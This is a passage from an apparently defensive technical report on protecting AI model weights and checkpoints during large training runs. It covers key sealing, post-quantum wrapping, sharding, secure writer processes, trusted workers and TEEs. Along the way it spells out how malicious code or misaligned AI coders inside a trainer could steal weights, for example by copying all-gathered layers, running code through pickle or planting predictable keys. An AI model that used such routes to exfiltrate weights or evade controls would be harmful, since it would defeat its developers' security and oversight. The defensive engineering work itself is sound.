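Another symmetric method replaces the key with its one-way hash after each save. Someone who steals the current key can compute every later key but no earlier one, so old checkpoints stay protected if the trainer has erased the old keys.

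### Sealing checkpoints that the trainer cannot reopen

Public-key cryptography uses one key to encrypt and a different one to decrypt. With it, a trainer can write checkpoints without being able to read old ones:

1. A service outside the trainer creates a key pair. It keeps the private key and gives the trainer the public key.
2. For each save, every rank generates a random data key and encrypts its own chunks with it.
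3. The rank seals the data key with the public key and stores the sealed copy beside its file.
4. The rank erases the data key.

The public key doesn't have to be secret. Public-key encryption is slower, but it adds almost no time here because it only encrypts the small data key. Each rank can also create its own data key, so the ranks don't need to share one.

The table compares sealing to using a single symmetric key for all checkpoints. In both cases, hostile code ran in the trainer for a while and the attacker can read checkpoint storage.

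| Checkpoints | One symmetric key in the trainer | Fresh data keys, sealed with a public key |
|---|---|---|
| Saved before the attack | Readable | Unreadable |
| Saved during the attack | Readable | Readable, because the code can copy the data keys or the weights |
| Saved after the company removes the code | Readable until the company changes the key | Unreadable |
| Forged by the attacker | The loader accepts them | The loader accepts them unless it also checks a signature |

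This goes well with the write-only storage role described earlier, because sealing protects old checkpoints if an attacker gets the files some other way.

Sealing has several limits. The trainer needs a checkpoint's data key to restore it, so a separate service must decide which key to release. Sealing also doesn't prove who wrote a checkpoint, because anyone with the public key can encrypt a file that opens correctly. And if research code can replace the public key with an attacker's, the attacker could read new checkpoints while the company couldn't, and could demand a ransom for them.

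A subtler attack targets step 2. A malicious package could make the "random" data keys predictable, for instance by deriving them from a secret the attacker knows. The checkpoints would look normal and restore correctly, but the attacker could decrypt any copy obtained later. The package wouldn't have to send anything outside the company's network, so a cap on outbound data wouldn't stop the attacker from learning the keys. Moving key generation and encryption to a separate process, or to the accelerator's hardware, would keep research code out of this step.

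### Post-quantum key wrapping

Most public-key encryption in use relies on RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could break both. AES-256 would be much harder to break. The wrapped key is therefore the weak point of a sealed checkpoint, even if the encryption on the 980 GB of weights is secure.

An attacker can copy encrypted checkpoints now and wait until the encryption can be broken. Rewrapping the data keys with a better algorithm later won't protect copies the attacker already has, so the choice of algorithm matters when the checkpoint is saved. Old weights lose commercial value as newer models appear, but a model with dangerous capabilities could still be worth decrypting years later.

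If someone finds a mathematical weakness in RSA or elliptic curves, an attacker may not need a quantum computer to break them. A company designing checkpoint encryption now therefore has good reason to start with post-quantum wrapping.

The US standard for this purpose is ML-KEM. It uses a public key to produce a random shared secret and a ciphertext, and only the private key can recover the secret from that ciphertext. The trainer uses the secret to wrap its data key. Each ciphertext takes 1,568 bytes in ML-KEM-1024, the strongest version, so storing one for each of 64 ranks would add about 100 KB to a 980 GB checkpoint.

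Newer algorithms have had less scrutiny and can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It also describes a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the standard, which doesn't affect AES as deployed. A cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026) considers the timing fortunate because the world is still choosing post-quantum algorithms and the ones that survive AI attacks will deserve more confidence.

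It is sensible to derive the wrapping key from both an ML-KEM secret and an elliptic-curve secret, because an attacker would then have to break both algorithms. The loader should accept only the algorithms listed in the trainer's configuration. If it used whichever algorithm the checkpoint named, an attacker with write access to the checkpoint could make the loader use a weaker one.

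## What splitting a checkpoint into shards does and does not hide

Large training jobs split the model across many ranks. A thief who only copies shard files or reads each rank's shard from memory would generally have to break into most of the ranks to get the weights. But code that runs inside a single rank can often get the whole model from there.

### What each rank holds and writes

Most large jobs combine several of the layouts below. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many smaller networks (experts) and use only a few of them for each piece of text.

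| Layout | What one rank holds | What it writes | Weights it receives from other ranks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | The full state | All of it, a share or nothing, depending on the software | None, because it already has them |
| Fully sharded data parallelism | A slice of every matrix | That slice | All of them, one layer at a time |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each large matrix in its layers | That slice | None |
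| Pipeline parallelism | Complete matrices for some layers | Those layers | None |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts, and usually a copy of the parts that all inputs use | Its experts, and perhaps a share of the rest | None |

If the 70-billion-parameter model's 980 GB state is fully sharded over 1,024 ranks, each rank holds and writes about 0.96 GB, including 137 MB of working weights.

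A job can use "sharded" data parallelism without sharding the weights. NVIDIA's *Megatron-FSDP* offers four settings, one of which shards only the optimizer state and leaves a full copy of the working weights on every rank.

A rank's file can also be much smaller than the share of the weights that the rank holds in memory. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that ByteDance uses to save and load checkpoints. One job trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs. It split each layer across 8 ranks, divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages, and ran 70 copies of the model split this way. Each rank needs about 6.3 GB of 16-bit weights, but ByteCheckpoint divides the writing among the copies, so a rank might write only 90 MB of them. An attacker who can read that rank's memory would then get 70 times as much of the weights as one who steals its file.

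### Stealing shards without running code

One file from the fully sharded job contains about 0.1% of the model and is useless by itself. To collect every shard from memory, an attacker would have to read all 1,024 ranks, which are spread across 128 servers with eight accelerators each.

Duplicate shards make this easier. PyTorch can shard a model within each group of ranks and keep a full copy in every group. If the 1,024 ranks form 16 groups of 64, the eight servers in any one group hold the whole model.

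In ByteDance's layout, the eight ranks that split a layer would normally share a server. A thief could then get all the working weights from 16 of the job's 1,120 servers, one for each pipeline stage.

A patient attacker might need only one server. Suppose each restart assigned servers to stages at random. The average number of restarts before one server had held all 16 stages would be

$$16\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{16}\right) \approx 54$$

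Meta's failure rate, scaled down to 8,960 GPUs, gives about four restarts a day, so collecting all the stages would take less than two weeks. The stolen stages would come from different training steps, but the weights change slowly late in training, so the assembled model might need little repair.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, propose a defense against this kind of gradual theft. They designed it for strangers who train a model together, each running part of the pipeline. Every so often, neighboring stages change their weights using a random matrix $T$ and its inverse:

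$$V \leftarrow VT, \qquad U \leftarrow T^{-1}U$$

Here $V$ is the last matrix of one stage and $U$ is the first matrix of the next. Their product stays the same, so the model still works, but a $V$ from one time no longer fits a $U$ from another. When the researchers combined mismatched layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the result performed about as badly as an untrained model. Repairing it took at least 60% of the compute needed to train from scratch.

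The method added only 1.6% to training time in their tests, but it would help a company less than it helps strangers. Shards from the same checkpoint still fit together, so the method doesn't protect against someone who copies a complete checkpoint. An attacker who sees the same input pass through the model at both times can also work out the missing matrix. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical in their setting, but research code inside a company could easily run the same test batch twice. Their training method is also designed for optimizers that keep only a running average of gradients, while Adam keeps a second average too.

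### Code in one rank can collect the whole model

A fully sharded rank needs all of a layer's weights to run that layer. PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024) explains that the ranks get these weights through an all-gather, in which every rank sends its slice to all the others. The all-gather happens before each layer's forward pass and usually again before its backward pass, because PyTorch frees the gathered copy in between to save memory.

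Every rank receives all 140 GB of working weights during each forward pass, even though it permanently holds only 137 MB of them. Malicious code in one rank can copy each layer as it arrives. If the model has 80 layers, each is about 1.75 GB, and code that copied one layer per step would have the whole model after 80 steps. Copying at that rate would slow training so little that it would be hard to notice.

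PyTorch also gives research code direct ways to get the weights:

- `unshard()` gathers the complete parameters of one part of the model.
- `full_tensor()` collects the other ranks' pieces of a tensor and joins them, according to PyTorch's *torch.distributed.tensor*.
- `set_custom_all_gather()` replaces PyTorch's all-gather with the developer's own code, which then handles every layer.

One rank can't complete an all-gather alone, because the call blocks until the other ranks join. This provides little protection, since all ranks normally run the same script.

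Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism expose fewer weights to code in a single rank, because their ranks exchange intermediate results instead of weights. But the ranks usually import the same packages, so a malicious package would run in all of them. Each copy could send out its own shard, or the copies could use the job's communication functions to collect the model on one rank.

Code that starts in only one rank may also be able to spread to others. DCP exchanges its plans using PyTorch's functions for sending Python objects between ranks, which rely on pickle. A compromised rank could therefore send the coordinator a "plan" that runs code when the coordinator unpickles it.

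### Why shards are not secret shares

Secret sharing is a cryptographic method that splits data into pieces so that a chosen number of them, called the threshold, can rebuild it. Fewer pieces reveal nothing. In Shamir's scheme, the best-known version, the pieces are points on a polynomial:

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_{t-1}x^{t-1}$$

The secret $s$ is the constant term of a polynomial $f$ of degree at most $t-1$ over a finite field. The other coefficients are random, and piece number $i$ is $f(i)$, for nonzero $i$. Any $t$ pieces determine the polynomial and therefore $s$. With only $t-1$ pieces, every possible secret fits equally well.

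Each checkpoint shard is a readable part of the model, so even one shard exposes some of the weights. An attacker with 900 of 1,024 shards has 88% of the weights, and retraining the missing part might be far cheaper than training a new model.

Using Shamir's scheme on the weights themselves would take a lot of storage, because each piece is as large as the original data. Splitting one 980 GB checkpoint into 1,024 pieces would take about a petabyte. The accelerators also need ordinary weights to compute with, so the ranks would have to keep recombining the pieces. Long and colleagues rule out both Shamir's scheme and computing on encrypted data because the overhead is prohibitive at scale.

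Secret sharing is much better suited to keys. A company could encrypt the checkpoint normally and split the 32-byte key into five pieces totaling 160 bytes. With a threshold of three, a thief who gets two pieces learns nothing about the key, and the company can lose two pieces and still recover it.

### Giving each rank its own key

Separate keys can make it harder to decrypt the stored shards together. Suppose an attacker has copied all the encrypted files from the job with 1,024 ranks on 128 servers, and can also read the keys held by any rank they gain access to.

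| Key arrangement | Data keys per checkpoint | What the attacker must reach to decrypt everything |
|---|---|---|
| One key for the whole job | 1 | Any 1 rank |
| One key per server | 128 | 1 rank on each of the 128 servers |
| One key per rank | 1,024 | All 1,024 ranks, on 128 servers |
| One key per rank, wrapped with a key that every rank holds | 1,024 | Any 1 rank |
| One key per rank, wrapped with a key that only a key service holds | 1,024 | All 1,024 ranks, or the key service |

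Giving each rank its own key adds little protection over giving each server its own key, because anyone who controls a server can read the data of all eight of its ranks. The ranks also usually run as the same user, which often lets them read each other's memory.

More importantly, these counts assume that the attacker must break into each rank separately. A malicious package that every rank imports gets all 1,024 keys at once. The keys total 32 KB, which would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second cap on outbound data in about a quarter of a second. Separate keys still help against a stolen server or a flaw that exposes one machine's memory, but they do little against untrusted research code.

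### Resharding mixes the shards

Separate keys work best when a job restores a checkpoint with the same layout it used to save it, because each rank then needs only its old key. A replacement server can receive the key of the rank it takes over.

If the layout changes, a new rank may need pieces of many old shards, because DCP reads every stored piece that overlaps the rank's tensors. Fully sharded PyTorch jobs split matrices by rows, so each of the 1,024 old ranks saved eight rows of an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix.

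| New layout | Old shards that each new rank reads for this matrix |
|---|---|
| 1,024 ranks, split by rows | 1 |
| 512 ranks, split by rows | 2 |
| 8 ranks, split by rows | 128 |
| 8 ranks, split by columns | 1,024 |

Tensor parallelism typically splits some matrices by rows and others by columns. If an evaluation job splits the model across eight GPUs this way, each of its ranks needs all 1,024 keys.

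#### How often companies reshard

Checkpoints were resharded about 190 times a day on ByteDance's platform over a six-month period. Wan and colleagues counted 1,870 cases when pre-training resumed, 13,080 when a model moved to another training stage, and 19,844 for evaluations. Around 95% were for a new stage or an evaluation, so the keys would often have to reach jobs other than the one that saved the checkpoint, and probably other teams.

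ByteDance used to run a separate job for each change of layout. The job downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded a new copy. On average, this took about 31 minutes for resuming training, 11 minutes for starting a new training stage and 10 minutes for running an evaluation.

ByteCheckpoint instead reshards while loading, as DCP and Megatron do. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, moving from 2,400 to 4,800 GPUs took 62 seconds, compared with 126 for Megatron's system. The reverse took 54 seconds, compared with 65 for Megatron's. These times cover the model and optimizer but not the data loader's state. Including that state raised the 62 seconds to 401.

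Part of the speed comes from dividing the reading among ranks that need the same weights. Each rank reads some of the tensors and sends them to the others over the links between GPUs. NVIDIA recommends a similar option for Megatron. If the shards were encrypted, a rank would also need keys for the data it reads for other ranks.

#### Ways to handle the keys

The simplest solution is to encrypt each checkpoint with one data key and give that key to every rank that restores the checkpoint. This works with any layout, but one compromised rank can decrypt the whole checkpoint.

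A key service could keep a separate key for each shard and rewrap only the keys that each new rank needs. This requires little data transfer, since giving all 1,024 keys to each of eight ranks moves only 256 KB. But each of those ranks could then decrypt every shard, so a layout change this large would remove the separation that the keys provided.

Keys tied to parts of the model would keep working through some changes in how the model is split, where keys tied to ranks would not work as well. For example, an 80-layer model could have one key per layer. If the pipeline grew from 8 stages to 16, each rank would need five keys instead of ten, and no one would have to re-encrypt any weights. NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.strategies.torch* already has an option to save tensors whose names share a prefix in a separate file, which would make this easier to build. Per-layer keys wouldn't help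 a fully sharded job, where every rank holds part of every layer and so needs all 80 keys.

The strongest separation comes from a resharding service, a small trusted program that runs no research code. It would decrypt the old shards, rearrange them and encrypt a new shard for each new rank, so no trainer would need another rank's old key. The service could work on one matrix at a time, without holding the whole model in memory. However, it would have access to every key, and each change of layout would require reading and writing up to 980 GB. Judging by ByteDance's old resharding jobs, this could take tens of minutes without careful engineering.

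A company could use per-rank keys for ordinary restarts and the service only when the layout changes. NVIDIA already recommends a similar division for speed. Megatron's default format for optimizer state saves and loads quickly but doesn't support changing how the model itself is split. Users switch to a slower, fully reshardable format when they need to do that.

### Exports that put the whole model in one process

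Most developers eventually want the model in an ordinary, unsharded form. NVIDIA calls this a consolidated checkpoint and notes that inference tools such as vLLM and SGLang can load it directly. Producing one often puts all the weights in a single process, so sharding no longer protects them there.

PyTorch makes it easy to combine the shards. With the `full_state_dict` and `cpu_offload` options, the ranks gather every tensor, and rank 0 receives the entire state dict in host memory. The function `dcp_to_torch_save` turns a stored DCP checkpoint into one file, and PyTorch recommends calling it on a single rank to avoid running out of memory. VeOmni's *HDFS FUSE Patch for DCP Consolidation* describes a third option, which merges the shards automatically after a save in safetensors format.

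Loading a consolidated file can put all the weights in one process again, even if the training job is fully sharded. One of PyTorch's readers loads the entire file on the coordinator, then broadcasts each tensor to all the ranks, which keep only their own slices. Fine-tuning an exported model this way therefore passes the whole model through every rank.

Evaluation jobs also often put all the weights on one server. The 140 GB of working weights fit on a server with eight GPUs, at 17.5 GB per GPU. The weights are still split into eight shards, but anyone who controls the server has the whole model.

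A company should therefore run exports in a dedicated program with few dependencies, not in research jobs. The program can read one matrix, join its pieces, encrypt the result and erase the plaintext before starting on the next. A large 16-bit matrix, 8,192 by 28,672, takes 470 MB, so a brief leak of the program's memory contents would expose only a small part of the model. Malicious code in the exporter could still save every matrix as it was processed, so the exporter belongs in the trusted code base. But it changes much less often than research code, which makes a thorough review practical.

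## Moving checkpoint writing into a separate process

Encrypting in the trainer leaves keys and storage credentials where research code can reach them, and splitting the keys among ranks doesn't change that. A separate writer process could hold them instead. PyTorch and NVIDIA already offer writer processes built for speed, but in both designs the trainer controls the writer completely. A writer that protects anything from the trainer needs a different design, and even then the current weights stay in the trainer's memory.

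### Why frameworks added writer processes

In an asynchronous save, the background thread that writes the checkpoint competes with the trainer's main thread for Python's global interpreter lock (GIL). The main thread queues accelerator operations ahead of time and needs the lock to run the Python code between them. The writing thread needs it to serialize objects and organize files. shayon.dev's *Understanding how GIL Affects Checkpoint Performance in PyTorch Training* (2026) explains that a waiting thread can request the lock after 5 milliseconds by default, so the lock keeps passing between the two threads. If the queue empties while the main thread waits for the lock, the accelerator sits idle.

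A separate process has its own Python interpreter and lock. PyTorch starts one at the first save and reuses it afterward, passing it the staged tensors through shared memory. PyTorch still uses a thread by default, and using a process requires setting `async_checkpointer_type` in `async_save`.

In the largest published test, described in *6x faster Async Checkpointing in PyTorch, using Cached Plans, no GIL contention* (April 2025), Wright, Vadakkanchery and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on 1,856 GPUs and cut the background part of each save from about 436 seconds to 67. Training slows during that period, and throughput fell as low as 45% of normal with the old method and 53% with the new one. If it had stayed that low throughout, each save would have delayed training by about 240 seconds with the old method and 31 seconds with the new one.

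Cached plans, which the same test introduced, probably account for more of this gain than the separate process does. Most saves in a run write the same tensors to the same places, so the ranks can coordinate a plan once and reuse it. The first save in the new setup used the separate process but had no cached plan, and it slowed training for 467 seconds, about as long as the old saves. Wright and colleagues attribute this mainly to starting the process. But startup takes only 2 to 5 seconds on one GPU, according to shayon.dev, so the missing plan seems a more likely cause.

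Google and PyTorch added the changes in stages in their Llama 3 405B test, and the results support the same conclusion. Caching plans and metadata removed 13 seconds of overhead from each save, and the separate process and pinned memory together removed another 4 seconds.

shayon.dev also ran a small test on one GPU, saving a 7.5 GB checkpoint every five steps. The average step took 591 milliseconds with a thread and 307 with a process. However, most of that difference came from a shorter staging pause. Adding pinned memory brought the average down to 280 milliseconds, yet ordinary steps between saves still took about 160, nearly the same as with a thread and well above the 108 they took without checkpointing. The author suspects that the writer and trainer were competing for processor cores.

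### NVIDIA's temporary and persistent writers

NVIDIA's *Async Checkpointing* describes running the writer either in a temporary process forked for each save or in a persistent process that is spawned. NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.strategies.async_utils* lists classes with the same names in Megatron Core.

A forked writer inherits any keys in the trainer's memory. Forking also works badly with GPUs, because the child inherits cleanup code that can crash when it tries to use the parent's GPU session, and it can inherit locks held by threads that no longer exist. NVIDIA has deprecated the forked writer and now uses the persistent writer by default.

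The persistent writer starts with a fresh interpreter and then waits for requests. The code from NVIDIA (2024) handles a save as follows:

1. The trainer puts a request on a queue, and Python pickles it. The request includes one function that stages the tensors and another that writes them.
2. The writer unpickles the request and calls the staging function. This function copies the tensors to host memory, using handles that give the writer direct access to the trainer's GPU memory.
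3. The writer signals that staging is complete, and training continues.
4. The writer calls the second function to write the files, then reports that it has finished.

The trainer therefore specifies the code that the writer runs. It also specifies the destination, the function that opens each file, and any transformation of the data, as in NVIDIA's file writer. Malicious code in the trainer could use any of these to run its own code in the writer.

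A process that holds the GPU handles can read the live weights as well as the staged copy. NVIDIA advises using the handles promptly, but the writer can keep them in a cache until it shuts down.

### PyTorch's CheckpointProcess

PyTorch has an experimental class called `CheckpointProcess` that wraps a writer process. The trainer creates one for its rank and connects to it through a pipe. The writer accepts three kinds of request: a ping to check that it is running, an instruction to write a checkpoint, and an instruction to exit.

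This looks like the narrow interface that a secure writer would need. But the trainer has full control from the start:

- **Launch.** The trainer spawns the writer, which runs as the same user and inherits the trainer's environment variables. Python's spawn method also normally loads the main training script again in the new process, along with every package that the script imports at the top level.
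- **Setup.** The trainer supplies one function to initialize the process and another to create the object that writes checkpoints. Either could do anything the writer has permission to do.
- **Requests.** Each write request is a pickled object containing the state dict, a path and any extra arguments. A malicious request could run code as the writer unpickles it, before the writer checks what kind of request it is.

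Python's *multiprocessing* documentation warns that a connection's `recv()` method unpickles data automatically, which is a risk unless the receiver can trust the sender. It advises authenticating the sender first, except on connections made with `Pipe()`, which `CheckpointProcess` uses. This exception is reasonable when both processes belong to the same program and neither needs to keep secrets from the other. But a checkpoint writer that must keep keys from research code can't trust the process at the other end.

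The trainer also unpickles the writer's replies, so a compromised writer could attack the trainer in the same way.

Writing checkpoints in a separate process speeds up training, but moving encryption into `CheckpointProcess` would at best protect the key from accidental logging. Malicious code in the trainer could still replace the setup function with one that returns the key, or read the key from the writer's memory, because Linux often lets a process inspect its child processes.

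### What a secure writer needs

A secure writer has to keep working correctly when every message from the trainer is hostile. The table compares such a design with `CheckpointProcess`.

| | `CheckpointProcess` | Secure writer |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The trainer spawns it as the same user | The server's management software starts it first, under another identity |
| Code | The trainer supplies functions and import paths | A signed program with its own libraries |
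| Messages | Pickled Python objects | A few fields in a fixed layout |
| Credentials and keys | The trainer can reach them | Only the writer can read them |
| Destination | The trainer sends a path | The writer builds the name from the job, step and rank |
| Size and frequency | No limits | An exact size for each rank and a minimum time between saves |

The simplest way to give the writer a separate identity is to run it under its own user account. The operating system then stops the trainer from reading the writer's memory and files, as long as research code can't gain administrator access. This is enough to stop an ordinary malicious package. The attacker described in the SL5 draft could plausibly use an unknown Linux flaw to take control of the whole server, so a stronger design would run the trainer in a virtual machine and keep the writer outside it.

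The messages can be very small because the layout rarely changes, which is also why cached plans work. The launcher can give the writer a list of tensor names, shapes and slices before training starts, and the writer can reject any change during the run. A save request then needs only a message type and a step number. Python's `recv_bytes` method reads raw bytes without unpickling them and can reject messages over a set length. A company could also implement the writer in a compiled language, without Python.

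The writer can treat the checkpoint's non-tensor values as a block of bytes with a maximum size and encrypt the block without interpreting it. Custom planners would have to be removed because they are code from the trainer.

The frequency limit stops the trainer from misusing a writer that otherwise works correctly. If malicious code requested a save every 20 seconds, the 70-billion-parameter model would produce 4.2 petabytes of checkpoints a day, which could fill the storage system. If a cleanup program kept only the 20 newest checkpoints, the code could also cause every good one to be deleted in under seven minutes. A minimum of five minutes between saves would cap the total at 282 terabytes a day and give staff more than an hour and a half to notice before the last good checkpoint was deleted.

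### One save and one restore

Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model trains on 64 accelerators, with one secure writer on each server of eight. A save would go as follows:

1. Before the trainers start, the launcher starts the writer and gives it the tensor list, a write-only storage credential and a public key for sealing data keys.
2. Each trainer connects through a local socket. The operating system tells the writer which user is connecting, so the writer doesn't have to believe an identity in a message. The writer gives each rank its own 15.3 GB region of shared memory.
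3. At each save, the trainer copies its shard into this region and sends the step number. Training continues.
4. The writer checks the request against its limits. It then reads the shared memory, encrypts each chunk with a new data key, and puts the ciphertext in its own private memory.
5. The writer uploads the ciphertext under a name it has built itself and overwrites the shared region.
6. When all eight writers have finished, one of them stores the index. Each trainer receives a short status code.

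The trainer could corrupt the checkpoint by changing the shared memory during step 4, but it could already do so by supplying corrupt weights in the first place. Changing the memory gives the trainer no control over the writer, because the writer never interprets the bytes in that memory.

Using a separate writer process adds little work to an ordinary asynchronous save. The trainer already stages the weights in host memory, and it can pin the shared region to speed up copying. Encrypting one server's 122 GB would take about 18 seconds on one core, or a little over 2 seconds on eight, at the AES-256-GCM speed measured in the CryptoTensors tests.

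A restore needs more sensitive permissions, so it should use a separate loader that exits when it finishes:

1. The launcher starts the loader with a read credential for one checkpoint. A key service decides whether to release that checkpoint's data keys.
2. The loader fetches the files, authenticates and decrypts them, and checks every tensor's length against the tensor list.
3. It puts the raw tensors in shared memory, and the trainer copies them to the accelerators.
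4. The loader overwrites the shared memory and exits, taking its keys and credential with it.

The trainer should not be able to choose which checkpoint to load. If it could, malicious code could request all the old checkpoints and receive them in plaintext without stealing a key. An automatic restart should therefore load only the job's latest good checkpoint. Rolling back further after a loss spike is rare enough that it can require approval from outside the trainer.

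With this split, someone who takes over the long-running writer can read the current saves but can't decrypt older ones. The writer and loader still depend on a storage client, which belongs in the trusted code base, but that client no longer shares a process with research code.

### The trainer already holds the weights

The main objection to moving checkpoint writing into a separate process is that a malicious package in the trainer doesn't need checkpoints. It can read the current weights from the trainer's memory with a few lines of Python, and late in training those weights are nearly as valuable as the finished model. Encrypting the stored copies doesn't prevent this, so a company could spend months building a secure writer and still lose the model.

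The objection is correct about the current weights, and no change to the writer can fix that, because the trainer has to read the weights to train. A secure writer is also a poor use of effort if a company stores only one model's checkpoints and expects attacks mainly through research code.

Most large developers, however, have more to lose than the current run. Malicious code in a two-day-old run would find nearly useless weights, but it might be able to use the trainer's storage credential to access a bucket that holds every finished model. With a secure writer, the trainer no longer holds that credential.

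The writer also lets the company restrict the trainer's network access. An ordinary trainer needs a route to storage, which malicious code could also use to send out the weights. Once the writer handles storage, the company can block all of the trainer's connections except those it needs for training. The code would then have to send the weights out through another server or through something like the training logs, which the company can keep small and monitor. This is arguably a bigger benefit than protecting the keys, but a firewall outside the trainer has to enforce the restriction.

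### Keeping research code away from the weights

Fully answering the objection requires taking research code out of the process that holds the weights. A controller process runs the experiment and sends commands to trusted workers, which do the training and saving. The operating system gives the controller no access to the memory where the weights are, so a malicious package in the controller can send bad commands but can't read a tensor directly.

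#### Monarch

PyTorch (2025) introduced Monarch as a "single controller" framework, in which one script directs all the machines in a large job. Usually, every rank runs its own copy of the script. Monarch sends commands separately from bulk data, which can move directly between GPUs, so the controlling script doesn't have to receive any weights. In one test, PyTorch used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 2,048 GPUs, with numerical results close to those of existing tools. PyTorch Conference (2026) still featured it in April.

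But Monarch isn't a security boundary. Researchers write Python classes called actors, and Monarch runs them in the worker processes beside the weights. Monarch can also copy code from the researcher's environment to the workers. An actor written to steal the weights could return them to the controller. To prevent this, a company would have to allow only a fixed set of reviewed actors and turn off code copying.

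#### Tinker

Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the AI company Thinking Machines, comes closer to the design a company would need. In Thinking Machines' *Tinker* documentation, the researcher's training loop runs on a machine without GPUs, and the service does the heavy computation. Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* lists the available commands, including these:

| Command | What the researcher's code sends | What it gets back |
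|---|---|---|
| `forward_backward` | Training examples and the name of a loss function | Loss, outputs and gradients |
| `optim_step` | Learning rate and other optimizer settings | A response when the update is complete |
| `save_state` | A name and an optional expiry time | The checkpoint's path |
| `load_state` | A checkpoint's path | No tensors |

Research code handles only names and paths, so saving and loading no longer expose plaintext to it. This also makes restores much safer than with an ordinary trainer. A malicious controller could load the wrong checkpoint, but only the worker would receive the plaintext.

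Researchers often need their own loss functions, which seems to require running their code next to the model. Thinking Machines avoids this by splitting the calculation. The service first runs a forward pass and returns $\ell_i$, the log probability that the model gives to each target token. The researcher's code computes the loss $L$ from these numbers, along with how much $L$ changes with each of them. By the chain rule, the gradient for a weight $w$ is

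$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell_i}\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial w}$$

The researcher's code can determine the first factor in each term without direct access to the model. It sends those values back to the service as weights on a standard loss, and the service computes the rest without ever receiving the researcher's loss function.

This requires an extra forward pass, which raises the total computation by about a third, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. The log probabilities also have to reach the controller. For a batch of 4 million tokens, at 4 bytes each, they take up 16 MB, which would need over two minutes to leave an enclave capped at 1 megabit per second. Common loss functions should therefore run inside the worker, after review. Tinker can also run some custom losses on its servers, but a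 company copying that feature would have to keep unreviewed code from running beside the weights again.

#### What a company would have to change

Thinking Machines designed Tinker for customers who are entitled to their own fine-tuned weights, so a company protecting weights from its researchers would have to remove several features.

Tinker lets a caller download a model's weights, optionally encrypted to as many as ten recipients that the caller names. Encryption protects the file on its way to those recipients, but a malicious caller could name itself. To prevent that, the company would have to choose the recipients by policy.

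The worker should also leave gradients out of its replies, because someone who knows the starting weights and receives every gradient could repeat the optimizer's arithmetic and calculate the current weights. Even with only the ordinary outputs, an attacker who collects enough of them could train an imitation of the model, so the worker should limit how much it returns.

Tinker also covers only part of what a frontier company does. It trains a small set of added weights with a method called LoRA and leaves the original model unchanged. Pre-training updates every weight, and researchers working on it often want to change the model's layers, the optimizer or how the job is split across chips, all of which involves code that has to run in the worker. Researchers could test such changes on small models that aren't worth stealing, then submit the successful ones for review before a large run.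 Companies already try many ideas at small scale first, so this may be less disruptive than it sounds, but problems that appear only at full scale would take longer to debug.

A company could build this on its own servers. AgentScope's TuFT server, for example, accepts commands from the standard Tinker client and can run on local machines.

### Comparing the three arrangements

The table assumes that an attacker controls the research code but has not broken into the writer, the worker or the operating system.

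| | Encryption in the trainer | Secure writer beside an ordinary trainer | Controller with a trusted worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current weights | Readable | Readable, but harder to send out if the company blocks the trainer's network access | Not directly readable |
| Stored checkpoints | Readable with one shared key; older ones protected if the trainer seals data keys and can't read storage | Protected, except for one that the trainer restores | Protected |
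| Credentials and keys | Readable | Protected | Protected |
| Code that could leak the current weights | The trainer and all research code | The trainer and all research code | The worker and its libraries |
| Effect on research | Very small | No custom planners; rollbacks may need approval | Changes to model or optimizer code need review |

Sealing data keys inside the trainer already protects older checkpoints fairly well and takes much less work than building a secure writer. The writer mainly adds two benefits. It keeps the storage credential and key generation away from research code, and it lets the company cut off the trainer's network access. These benefits are worth the effort when many models share a storage system.

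Of the three, only a trusted worker protects the current weights from research code, so it is the right goal for a company that expects malicious packages or misaligned AI coders. A company can build the secure writer first without disrupting its researchers. The writer would still be useful after they move to a controller, because it keeps the storage client and credentials out of the worker.

The worker would be a fairly large program because it would need PyTorch or something similar, CUDA, the library that handles communication between GPUs, and the model's own code. The company can freeze and review specific versions of these, which it can't do with research code that changes every day. But each save would still put plaintext weights in host memory, where the operating system and anyone with full control of the server could read them.

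## Encrypting weights before they leave the accelerator

If the accelerator encrypted each shard before copying it to host memory, the operating system, writer process, storage client and disks would handle only ciphertext. Of the four full plaintext copies that can exist during an asynchronous save, only the one in accelerator memory would remain.

Encrypting weights on the accelerator protects them only if the accelerator also blocks unencrypted copies and never releases the key. GPUs can already run the encryption. For *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), Lee, Wang and colleagues wrote their own GPU programs for AES-GCM. But in an ordinary job, the Python process on the host controls the GPU, so malicious code there could skip the encryption and copy the weights directly. The company therefore also needs a way to check that the accelerator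 enforces both restrictions.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Code inside it can work on plaintext secrets, while the operating system, the server's administrators and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) can't read or change its memory. Intel's SGX isolates part of a single program, called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate an entire virtual machine, called a confidential VM, including its operating system.

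Attestation lets someone outside check what a TEE is running before trusting it with secrets. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022), in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, describe the usual method, which would work as follows for a training job:

1. The chip holds a secret that never leaves it. The manufacturer certifies a public key that the chip derives from this secret.
2. When the TEE starts, the chip computes a cryptographic hash, or measurement, of the code it loads.
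3. The chip signs a report of these measurements with a key that traces back to the manufacturer's certificate.
4. The company's key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with its list of approved versions. If they match, it sends the decryption keys in a form that only this TEE can open.

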